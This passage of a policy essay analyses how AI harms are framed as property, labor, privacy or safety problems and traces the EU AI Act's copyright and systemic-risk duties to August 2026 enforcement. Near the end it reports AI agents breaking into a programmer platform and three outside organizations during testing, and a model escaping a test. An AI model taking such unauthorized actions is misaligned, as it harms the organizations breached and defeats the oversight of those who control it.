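# AI harms framed as property, labor, privacy or safety problems: who gains from each, and what it does for catastrophic-risk governance

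## How the description of a harm decides who can act and what they can win

People who object to the same artificial intelligence (AI) system may describe its harm in different ways. A novelist may call it theft of creative work, a union a threat to jobs, a regulator misuse of personal data, and a security official a danger to the public. Since 2021, courts, contract negotiators and legislatures in Europe and the United States have been dealing with AI as a problem of property, labor, privacy and safety at the same time.

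How an AI harm is described largely settles who may complain, to which body, and what they get if they win. It also affects catastrophic-risk governance (the laws, bodies and practices meant to prevent AI from causing mass death, vast damage or loss of human control). For example, a government could make AI companies pay every novelist whose book they copied and still not know whether the companies' models could help someone build a weapon.

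### Framing and blame

A framing is a description of a problem that sets out what the harm is, who caused it, who suffers and what should happen next. The term comes from communication research. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as picking out some aspects of something and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. In Entman's example, American reporters during the cold war treated certain civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong, and US support for the other side as the remedy.

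The best-known evidence that framing changes choices is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When one program would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the certain option. When other subjects saw the same options described as 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die, only 22 percent chose the certain option.

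That experiment fits AI imperfectly. Its two versions describe identical outcomes, whereas people who call a model stolen property and people who call it a weapon are describing different facts, and may both be right. Entman's remarks about omission apply better. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's aggression, war now or sanctions now with war likely later. Elites did not argue for negotiation, reporters did not cover it, and so it gained few supporters. A debate about AI that deals only with payment for training data could leave out rules on releasing models in the same way. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anybody.

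Most framings contain a story about blame. The political scientist Deborah Stone developed this idea in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989). Stone's scheme, which the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* summarizes from a later book, has four kinds of story. In an accidental story, fate or luck caused the harm, as with a hurricane. In an intentional story, someone caused it knowingly, as when a company chose profit over controlling its pollution. In a mechanical story, a person's will works through something with no will of its own, such as a machine or a rigid routine. In an inadvertent story, people acted on purpose but were careless or failed to foresee the side effects.

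Describing a problem as something other than an accident makes someone answerable for it. Rightsholders (the people or companies that own copyrights, often publishers or labels rather than authors) describe the harm from AI as intentional, because the company knew that the books it used belonged to others. Safety advocates more often describe the harm as inadvertent, caused by a company that builds something for profit without understanding what it can do. A company whose model has helped a criminal would rather describe the harm as the criminal's intentional act.

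Some descriptions of harm are much easier to check than others. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, then paired optimists with pessimists. On existential risk from AI, 82 percent of the pairs held conclusions that could not both be true, compared with 37 percent on jobs. The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts, but they disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what. Podcast guests don't represent litigants or legislators, but the finding suggests that anyone who argues from safety is at a disadvantage, because a court can establish whether a company copied a book but has no comparable way to establish what next year's model will do.

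Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, called "safety" a "boundary object", a term that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on what it means. A 2022 White House document used the word for audits, limited use of data and protection from discrimination, while a 2024 California bill used it for preventing mass casualties and enormous financial damage. Only the California sense bears directly on catastrophe, and Wang pointed out that a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

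### Why some victims organize and others do not

A grievance needs people to press it, but the economist Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people in large groups will not act together on a shared interest, even when every member would gain and all agree on the method. One member's contribution makes no noticeable difference, and each member gets the benefit anyway if the others succeed. Olson borrowed an illustration from Samuel Johnson, who thought that most English people would vote to bring back the exiled Stuart kings but would not give twenty shillings to do it.

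Olson made exceptions for small groups and for large ones that can compel their members or offer them a separate reward for joining. Concentrated interests, where a few people each have much to gain or lose, therefore have an advantage over diffuse interests, where many people each have a little at stake. A handful of large publishers can agree on a lawsuit more easily than a million readers can. Unions are large groups, and Olson concluded that in most circumstances they could not survive without some form of compulsory membership. Consumers, taxpayers and people with an interest in peace have no such means of organizing, and Olson counted them among the groups "who suffer in silence".

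The people who would die in an AI catastrophe are also hard to organize, and they have the further disadvantage of not yet knowing who they are. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching text on political tactics from The Political Analyst's Toolkit, makes this point about future victims of gun violence. Olson allowed an exception in a footnote. If a cause promises a large enough benefit, a minute share of it, or a minuscule increase in its probability, may be worth more to one person than that person's share of the cost. Olson had utopian movements in mind and doubted that this was the best way to explain them. The same reasoning applies equally well to averting extinction, and it may help explain why a few people devote their careers to the subject.

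James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist, sorted rules into four types by whether the few or the many get the benefits and whether the few or the many bear the costs. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of Wilson's book for lawyers, sets out the four types. The AI cases in the table's last column are illustrations.

| Who benefits | Who pays | Wilson's name for the politics | An AI case |
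|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest group politics | Publishers seek license fees from AI companies |
| A few | Many | Client politics | Data center owners seek a tax break |
| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | AI companies must pay for tests that protect the public |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Taxpayers fund retraining for anyone who loses a job |

"Entrepreneurial" here describes politicians or campaigners who find it worthwhile to speak for people who are not organized. Safety rules usually need such an advocate, because the companies that would pay for the rules are already organized and the beneficiaries are not.

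Critics have found two weaknesses in the table. Peter Schuck, whose objection DeLong reports, asked what happens in the common case where no one knows how the costs and benefits will fall, as is true of much AI policy. The Political Analyst's Toolkit objects that the distribution of costs and benefits is a product of politics and can change. US copyright law, for example, lets owners collect statutory damages, which are fixed sums per infringed work, without proving any actual loss. This can make a case worth a law firm's time even when the harm is spread across many owners.

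People with a diffuse interest sometimes win by finding an ally with money at stake. The economist Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gives the classic example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close. Yandle had joined a federal council in 1976 to review costly regulations and unexpectedly found that some industry representatives were afraid of losing those regulations. They wanted protection from competition, new technology and losses.

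The Cato Institute's *Bootleggers, Baptists and Recent Experience* describes a stronger version of the theory, in which a regulation needs both bootleggers and Baptists to emerge and endure. Taken literally, this would rule out Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, in which a rule passes even though the only organized groups oppose it. Yandle's argument is more useful as a reason to look at who else supports a rule and what they would gain. It does not show whether the rule is good, since the Baptists may be right about alcohol regardless of who else supports the rule.

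### Permission or payment

The value of a legal right depends on how the law protects it. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) explained that every legal system must decide both who has an entitlement, such as the right to make noise or to have silence, and how to protect it. Under a property rule, nobody may take the entitlement without the owner's consent, so the owner sets the price and can refuse to sell. Under a liability rule, someone may take it by paying a price set by others, usually a court, even if the owner would have asked for more. An inalienability rule forbids the sale even when both sides are willing. The same house can come under all three rules. A neighbor can get it only if the owner agrees to sell, the government may take it for a public purpose if it pays compensation, and an owner who is drunk cannot sell it.

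A property rule lets an author get an injunction, a court order to stop the use, while a liability rule gets the author only payment. Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* gives the standard teaching that property rules fit where the thing is hard to value in advance and bargaining costs little, and liability rules fit where value is clearer and bargaining costs a lot. Books used to train AI fit neither description, because bargaining with a million authors is very expensive and nobody knows what one book adds to a model. Scholars also still dispute the general claim. *Optional Law in Property* describes a line of articles that favor liability rules even where bargaining costs little, and the property scholars who reject them.

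The choice between a veto and a payment matters less for catastrophic risk than it does for authors. Whether an owner consents or takes the money, the company is still free to train and release its model. A ban on releasing models that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is closer to an inalienability rule. Nobody can sell the company permission, because most of the people in danger are not party to the sale.

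### Suing after the harm or regulating before it

The law can discourage dangerous conduct by making injurers pay for harm afterwards or by imposing rules beforehand. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two approaches on four factors: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether injurers could pay in full for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

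The reasoning is clearest in a small mathematical model from the year before, which Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked out for accidents in general. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. Society does best when the company chooses *x* to minimize

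*x* + *p(x)* · *h*

A company that has only lawsuits to fear minimizes something else:

*x* + *p(x)* · *q* · min(*h*, *y*)

*q* is the probability that someone sues after the harm, and *y* is the value of the company's assets. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, since nobody can collect more than the company has. Suppose an accident would do $500 billion of damage, the company is worth $50 billion, and there is an even chance of a suit. The company will take the care appropriate to a $25 billion accident, one-twentieth of the true size. It would take the same care if the damage doubled to $1 trillion.

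Shavell noted that this is a problem even for large firms, because they can cause more harm than they can pay for. A lawsuit is also less likely when harm is spread over many people or hard to trace to its source. A serious AI-assisted attack could have all three features.

Regulation also has a flaw in the model, because the regulator cannot see how much harm each company might do and so sets one standard suited to the average. Low-risk companies then spend too much on precautions and high-risk companies too little. If companies could always pay damages and victims always sued, lawsuits alone would be best. If both conditions hold only partly, Shavell found that it is usually best to combine lawsuits with regulation. The standard should then be laxer than under regulation alone, because the riskier companies will exceed it for fear of being sued. If lawsuits deter very little, the regulator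 should set the standard as though they did not exist.

Lawsuits save on enforcement costs because a court looks into a company's carelessness only after someone gets hurt, while a regulator has to check compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong. Shavell (2012) bases a case for negligence suits on this saving in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. The saving is worth little if the first accident is the one that had to be prevented. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer added that courts and regulators both make mistakes, and that regulation which displaces lawsuits may be efficient where the social returns to an activity exceed the expected harm from too little precaution. People dispute how large that expected harm is for the most capable AI models.

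### One model, four complaints

A hypothetical company scrapes a million books from the internet, along with the chat logs of an online help desk where customers discussed their bills and illnesses with staff. It trains a model on them and releases the model. Several businesses replace their help desk staff with it. A year later, an attacker uses the model to break into a hospital's network, and patients die.

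In the United States, the owners of the books can sue for copyright infringement in federal court. Authors who have signed their copyright over to a publisher may depend on the publisher to sue. The company will plead fair use, a US defense that allows some copying without permission and that courts judge on four factors. If the defense fails, the company may owe damages, or a judge may order it to stop using the books. The company may well prefer to settle or buy a license. All of this happens after the copying, often by years, and a company with a license can still train a model that is just as useful to the attacker.

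The help desk staff have a grievance against the company that built the model, but their leverage is over the employers who installed it. With a union, they can bargain for notice, pay, retraining or a limit on replacement, and can strike if bargaining fails. Any terms they win take effect with the contract and bind only the employers who sign it. Without a union, American workers generally have no legal claim for losing a job to a machine.

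The people whose conversations are in the logs can complain to a data protection authority, a public regulator of personal data, in countries that have one. Some can also sue. The authority may be able to fine the company, order it to delete the logs or make it stop using them. It doesn't have to wait for anyone to suffer a measurable loss, and it can sometimes act before the model is released. Its inspectors would ask where the logs came from and whether the company had a lawful reason to use them, but they wouldn't usually ask whether the model can hack into hospitals.

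Before the attack, the model's dangerous abilities have no identifiable victim, so someone has to act for the public. That could be a safety regulator, if the legislature has created one with the power to demand tests and to block a release or attach conditions to it. After the attack, the hospital and the families can sue, but they would have to show that the model's help made a difference and that the company should be liable for what the attacker did.

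| Framing | Who can complain | Where | What they can win | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Owners of the books | Civil court, or talks over a license | Damages, a license fee, sometimes an order to stop | After the copying, often years later |
| Labor | Staff, mainly through a union | Contract talks, strikes, arbitration | Pay, notice, limits on use by that employer | With the next contract |
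| Privacy | People in the chat logs | Data protection authority or court | Deletion, a fine, an order to stop using the data | Before or after release |
| Safety, before an attack | A public body, if one exists | Regulator's own procedure | Tests, conditions, delay or refusal of release | Before release |
| Safety, after an attack | The hospital and the families | Civil court | Compensation, up to what the company can pay | After the deaths |

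The book owners have the clearest claim of anyone in the example, though they have the least connection with the hospital. Of the remedies in the table, only a safety regulator's conditions on release target the abilities the attacker used. A privacy order could happen to save the patients by delaying the model.

### Five tests for preventing catastrophe

Whether a complaint is just and whether it helps prevent disaster are separate questions. Authors may deserve all the money they win, but their winning it may not make the next model any less dangerous. The following tests cover only whether a complaint reduces that danger.

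1. *Does the framing produce information about dangerous abilities?* Shavell's regulator sets the wrong standard because it cannot see the risks. A list of the books in a training set does nothing about that. Tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a pathogen do, provided that someone outside the company sees the results. Shavell also considered a case in which the regulator knows something about the risk that companies do not, and there regulation can correct companies that underestimate it.

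2. *Can it stop or condition a release beforehand?* When the harm could exceed everything the company owns, the threat of a bill afterwards is too weak. Release can also be irreversible. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, cannot call back the copies.

3. *Does it build expert public bodies?* A lawsuit ends and the judge goes on to something else, whereas an agency can keep its staff and learn from one model to the next. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on research about regulation to argue that firms lack the independence to monitor themselves, and that their routines can filter out the very information about risk that a regulator is looking for. The essay also cites scholars who think governments have to rely on companies, because that is where the expertise and the money are. If they are right about the present, the case for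 building public expertise is stronger.

4. *Does its coalition last once its members are paid?* A publisher that joins a campaign against an AI company may have no further quarrel once it has a license, and may even come to depend on the company's success. The diffuse public that remains is the kind of group Olson expected to stay unorganized.

5. *Does it cover the most capable models?* A standard suited to the average company is too lax for the one that could do the most harm. Rules that bind a single industry's employers, or that reach only companies without the money for a license, may miss the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Coverage of those models is still not enough by itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay criticizes governance that concentrates on models, and compares it to rebuilding the levees after Hurricane Katrina, for $14.5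 billion, when hollowed-out public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. In the hospital example, the attacker needed a capable model and also a network that was open to attack.

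## From 2021: how the EU AI Act came to hold both copyright and safety duties

The EU's AI Act sets both copyright and safety duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union. These models can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. Each company must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the model's training data. Companies that offer the most capable models must also test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. One office in Brussels enforces both sets of duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, included neither set in its original proposal.

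### A law about uses

The Commission published its proposal on April 21, 2021. It followed the pattern of product safety law and sorted AI systems by intended use. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024) describe the resulting levels in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*. Some uses, such as social scoring, are illegal. High-risk uses come with duties to manage risk, keep documentation and let humans oversee the system. People who talk to a chatbot must be told that it is a machine. Most other AI has no new rules.

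This scheme suits a program with one purpose. Software that ranks job applicants affects people's livelihoods, so the first draft treated employment, like education, as high-risk. A model that can rank applicants, write poems and explain chemistry does not fit any one risk level. Lawmakers could call it high-risk because some customer might use it for a high-risk purpose, or they could regulate the customer instead of the model.

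The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its version of the Act on December 6, 2022. It added Title IA for systems that serve many purposes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), a law firm's commentary, called the text broadly more business-friendly than the Commission's proposal, with a slightly narrower definition of AI and an extra step before a system counted as high-risk. BusinessEurope (2022), a business federation, praised the Council's work on both points but was still "gravely troubled" that the Act would limit Europe's use of AI.

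### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's lobbying is unusually well documented, because the Commission had to release records of it under freedom of information rules. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published the main document, a seven-page white paper from September 2022. Three OpenAI employees had met Commission officials that June and said they worried the law would class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In the white paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. Microsoft and Google had already lobbied for the same division of responsibility between developers and customers.

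OpenAI also made narrower requests in the white paper, including that lawmakers drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It asked for exceptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description, or exam questions that a teacher would then check. It also wanted to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment.

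OpenAI supported all this by describing the precautions it already took against misuse. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, thought it inconsistent for the company to boast of its safety measures but resist making them a legal minimum. A Commission official who knew about the June meeting told Perrigo that OpenAI had not explained what good regulation would look like.

OpenAI got much of what it wanted. Lawmakers dropped the amendment on human-like output and added an exemption for systems that merely assist a human decision. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another advocacy group. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its views. The changes are weak evidence of OpenAI's own influence, since two much larger companies were asking for similar things. The lobbying does show that both sides could use the safety framing. OpenAI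 presented its voluntary precautions as a reason for lighter rules, while its critics wanted the same precautions to be compulsory.

### Parliament adds both duties in 2023

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, shortly before the Council adopted its text. Chun and colleagues write that ChatGPT's rapid spread caught European policymakers off guard and led to significant changes in the law. Members of the European Parliament wanted separate rules for general-purpose models if those models were not going to be high-risk systems.

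They called these models "foundation models". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* defines them as models that learn from broad data at scale, produce general output and can adapt to many tasks. Perrigo summarized the text as requiring developers to assess risks, prevent the models from generating illegal content, and disclose whether they had trained them on copyrighted material. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported the new category.

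A Verge article, reproduced on the site techyes, called the copyright rule a late addition to the draft and pointed out that OpenAI and some of its competitors had avoided scrutiny by refusing to detail their training data.

The people who demanded disclosure because they believed that AI companies had taken their work already had a kind of veto under European copyright law. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains that a 2019 directive permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right. Once the right is reserved, an AI developer needs the rightsholder's authorization. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, this is a property rule that applies only if the owner invokes it. An owner who doesn't know who copied a work has trouble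 enforcing the veto, so a duty to disclose makes the existing right more valuable without changing it.

Parliament adopted its position on June 14, 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), a lawyers' network. Members could vote for it whether they cared mainly about copyright or about dangerous models. The copyright and safety duties now both depended on putting binding obligations on the developers of general-purpose models.

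### France, Germany and Italy object

That step nearly failed during negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. On November 10, 2023, Euractiv reported that French opposition to any regulation of foundation models, with support from Germany and Italy, had put the whole law at risk. Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023) then described an informal paper in which the three governments proposed instead that developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Penalties would come only after systematic breaches and a proper analysis of what had gone wrong.

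According to TechInformed, the three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation" and opposed "un-tested norms". Developers would have to write model cards, which give information about a model. The governments said the Act should regulate the application of AI and not the technology, because the inherent risks lay there. They also hoped European technical standards could adapt to unforeseeable developments, which is a reasonable hope when the law takes years to amend.

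Their main argument is sound for hiring software, where the employer is easy to find and can check how the software behaves in that job. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Anyone using the model for that purpose will not comply with duties for users, so the developer is often the only party a regulator can reach before the harm occurs.

A parliamentary official told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war". In a letter to the German government on November 28, AI experts warned that an Act without rules for foundation models would go down as a historic failure. The letter was the clearest intervention from people worried about the most powerful models, and they were defending the same binding duties that rightsholders needed.

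The French position was partly commercial. Chun and colleagues recount that President Emmanuel Macron lobbied openly for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, a young Paris company. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha were also pressing for lighter rules. But France also has authors and publishers whose work these companies might be using, and a culture ministry that represents their interests. If the codes of conduct had replaced Parliament's rules, the duty to disclose copyrighted training data would probably have disappeared too, or at least lost its penalties.

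The conflict within France was still visible after the law passed. The Higher Council for Literary and Artistic Property, which advises the French culture minister, set up a task force under the law professor Alexandra Bensamoun. In December 2024 the council received a report from Bensamoun and Ferreira (2024) on the template for AI companies' training-data summaries. The council was thus working out how to apply a duty that might not have existed if the French negotiating position had prevailed a year earlier.

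### The December 2023 deal

After three days of talks, negotiators from Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on December 9, 2023. They kept binding rules for general-purpose models, separate from the risk levels for particular uses. They set stricter rules for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

The law separates the classes by training computation, presuming that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Chun and colleagues report that this threshold was a compromise between Parliament, which seems to have wanted 10^24, and the Commission, which seems to have wanted 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would have had systemic-risk duties under the lower figure, but under the agreed one it has them only if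 the Commission designates it. The threshold is easy to check, but computation is only a rough guide to danger. Better training methods can also produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so the law allows some of the technical criteria to be adjusted later.

Open-source developers got part of what Macron had sought. They are exempt from some of the ordinary duties, unless their models are classed as models with systemic risk, but they all still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. Rightsholders thus obtained a duty that applies to nearly every general-purpose model, while the safety duties apply to a small number.

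The details came in stages. The Commission's working definition of a general-purpose model is one that can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the main duties for providers of both kinds of model, and Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) gives the fines.

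| | Copyright and transparency | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Where in the Act | Article 53 | Articles 51 and 55 |
| Which models | General-purpose models, in practice above 10^23 operations | General-purpose models above 10^25 operations |
| What the company must do | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of training content | Evaluate the model, test it against attacks, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft |
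| Who sees the result | The public sees the summary, officials and business customers see the documentation | Mainly the Commission |
| Open-source models | Must still have the copyright policy and the summary | No exemption |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million | The same |

The fine is the higher of the two amounts, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion. That is far more than most companies would need to spend on a decent copyright policy, but little compared with the harm from a serious AI-assisted attack. Shavell's model suggests that a penalty so far below the harm would produce too little care. For the safety duties, the Commission's power to keep a model off the market therefore matters more than the fine.

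Companies must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing a model in the systemic-risk class, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. This gives the regulator a chance to act before the model is released.

### How much training data to disclose

The Act came into force in August 2024 without settling how detailed the training-data summary had to be. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called training data one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. A very detailed summary would help competitors as well as rightsholders looking for copying.

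The Commission ran a consultation from July to September 2024 and received over 430 responses, according to its *General FAQ*. It published the template in July 2025. Companies must describe their public and private datasets and list the large public ones. For web data, they must name their crawlers (the programs that collect pages), say when they collected it, and list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

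A large company that scrapes a million domains has to list 100,000 of them. A newspaper's website will probably be on the list, but a novelist's small personal site probably won't. Listing the novelist's site wouldn't help anyway if it only has extracts and the company got the novel from a pirate library. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they used material from particular domains. It will not audit the use of individual works, according to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*.

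The digital-rights group Open Future, which had proposed its own template, responded in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. It welcomed the Commission's recognition that people might need the summary to protect privacy, academic freedom or freedom from discrimination, as well as copyright. But it complained that broad ranges had replaced exact figures for the size and composition of datasets. The disclosure duty that Parliament had added for copyright could therefore serve other people too, though with less information than Open Future thought necessary.

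### Two complaints about one code

The Act leaves open what counts as adequate risk assessment or an adequate copyright policy, so the Commission's AI Office had outside experts write a Code of Practice. A company that signs the Code can follow it to show that it complies with the law, while one that refuses must show compliance some other way.

The third draft, in March 2025, annoyed both of the groups that had benefited from the 2023 deal. Meyer (2025) reported in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack 'fundamentally flawed' plan* that organizations of film producers, book publishers, record companies and journalists would rather have no code than this one. The only form of refusal that AI companies had to obey without exception was robots.txt, a file that site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away, and many crawlers ignore it. The draft also called only for "reasonable efforts"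 to avoid piracy websites, and dropped a requirement that companies be open about how they handled refusals.

A few days earlier, some of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act made a similar complaint about safety. They said the draft contradicted the Act by heavily weakening the requirements to test models for systemic risks, and that this could seriously harm elections and the European economy. The Commission told both groups that the Code was a compromise and that it would review the final version before deciding whether to approve it. Meyer noted that the drafters were under heavy lobbying and political pressure from the United States.

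Rightsholders and safety-minded lawmakers had the same opponents that week and disliked the same document, but they issued separate statements with different demands. The rightsholders preferred no code at all, which could have seriously hurt the lawmakers' cause. Companies would still have had to comply with Article 55, but the AI Office would have had no agreed description of good risk management and would have had to argue the question with each company.

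### Who signed

The experts finished the Code on July 10, 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes three separately written chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two apply to every general-purpose model, and the third only to models with systemic risk. The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two European developers whose interests had been so prominent in November 2023, also signed the whole Code, so they accepted the copyright chapter as well.

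Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*, xAI expressed support for AI safety and called the copyright provisions "an over-reach". The company still has copyright duties and, as the Commission points out, has to show by other means that it meets them.

Meta did not sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Authors were suing Meta in the United States at the time over its use of a library of pirated books, so the company had a particular reason to be wary of promises about copyright, but Kaplan objected to the Code as a whole.

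If companies had been able to sign only the entire Code, xAI might well have stayed out over copyright, and the AI Office would have had one fewer frontier developer committed to the Code's safety practices. But separate chapters also let companies choose the duties they find less burdensome. The major Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are not on the list of signatories.

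### The copyright duty in practice

The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Companies that had released a model before that date have until August 2027 to make it comply.

Many companies disclosed very little during the year without penalties. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary that followed the template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* made the same complaint about major new models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, whose documentation named only general categories of data.

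The approach of enforcement changed this, at least on paper. In August 2026, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin found 39 summaries and thought another 20 models should have had one (AIAL, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). They gave most of the summaries a C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness. No company had listed the websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the researchers allowed that one summary might legally cover both. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer whose summary they could find.

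Mistral's summaries show how partial the gain for rightsholders was. The company publishes separate summaries for models in the same family, which the researchers liked because the differences between such models can matter legally. But it does not name its crawlers, so a French publisher cannot learn from the summary which one to block.

### The safety duty in practice

The AI Office's dealings with developers over safety were at first friendlier and more dependent on goodwill. It held private talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, about how a company assesses and reduces risk. These talks are still its preferred tool.

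The case of Mythos, an Anthropic model that had raised concerns about cyberattacks, showed the limits of this approach. Until the Commission's powers took effect in August 2026, the officials responsible for judging a potentially dangerous model could see it only if its developer agreed. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was still under pressure to give EU institutions access to Mythos. Anthropic had declined a meeting with members of Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it would ensure access, if needed, once it had those powers. Anthropic later offered ENISA access.

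From August 2, 2026, the Commission could demand information and access to a model for testing, impose fines, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the most important risks from systemic-risk models, which include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Office also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises the office.

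The AI Office is small for this task. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people there work on AI safety, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. Even so, these staff provide lasting public expertise of a kind that a copyright lawsuit does not create.

The AI Office's first use of its new powers covered both copyright and safety. On August 24 it sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Mätzler adds that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) put the number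 of recipients at more than 30, in the United States, Europe and Asia. Regnier said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such requests are preliminary and may not lead to a formal investigation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in an interview that the Commission had not written to some developers because it was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

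By then safety had become urgent. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into a popular platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic said its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by the end of the month. On September 11 Regnier told journalists that providers should get their house in order and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) observed in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

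It may not be able to carry out that threat in a case like this. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating the two companies, and that the incidents raised doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The definition that Chun and colleagues quote excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so a company could argue that a model still in testing was not yet a general-purpose model in the legal sense. The Commission could answer that the duty to notify it begins during development, and that an incident involving a model already on sale falls under the Act wherever it happens. If the companies' reading is right, the law has a gap where a loss of control may be most likely, since developers test their most capable models before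 they sell them.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

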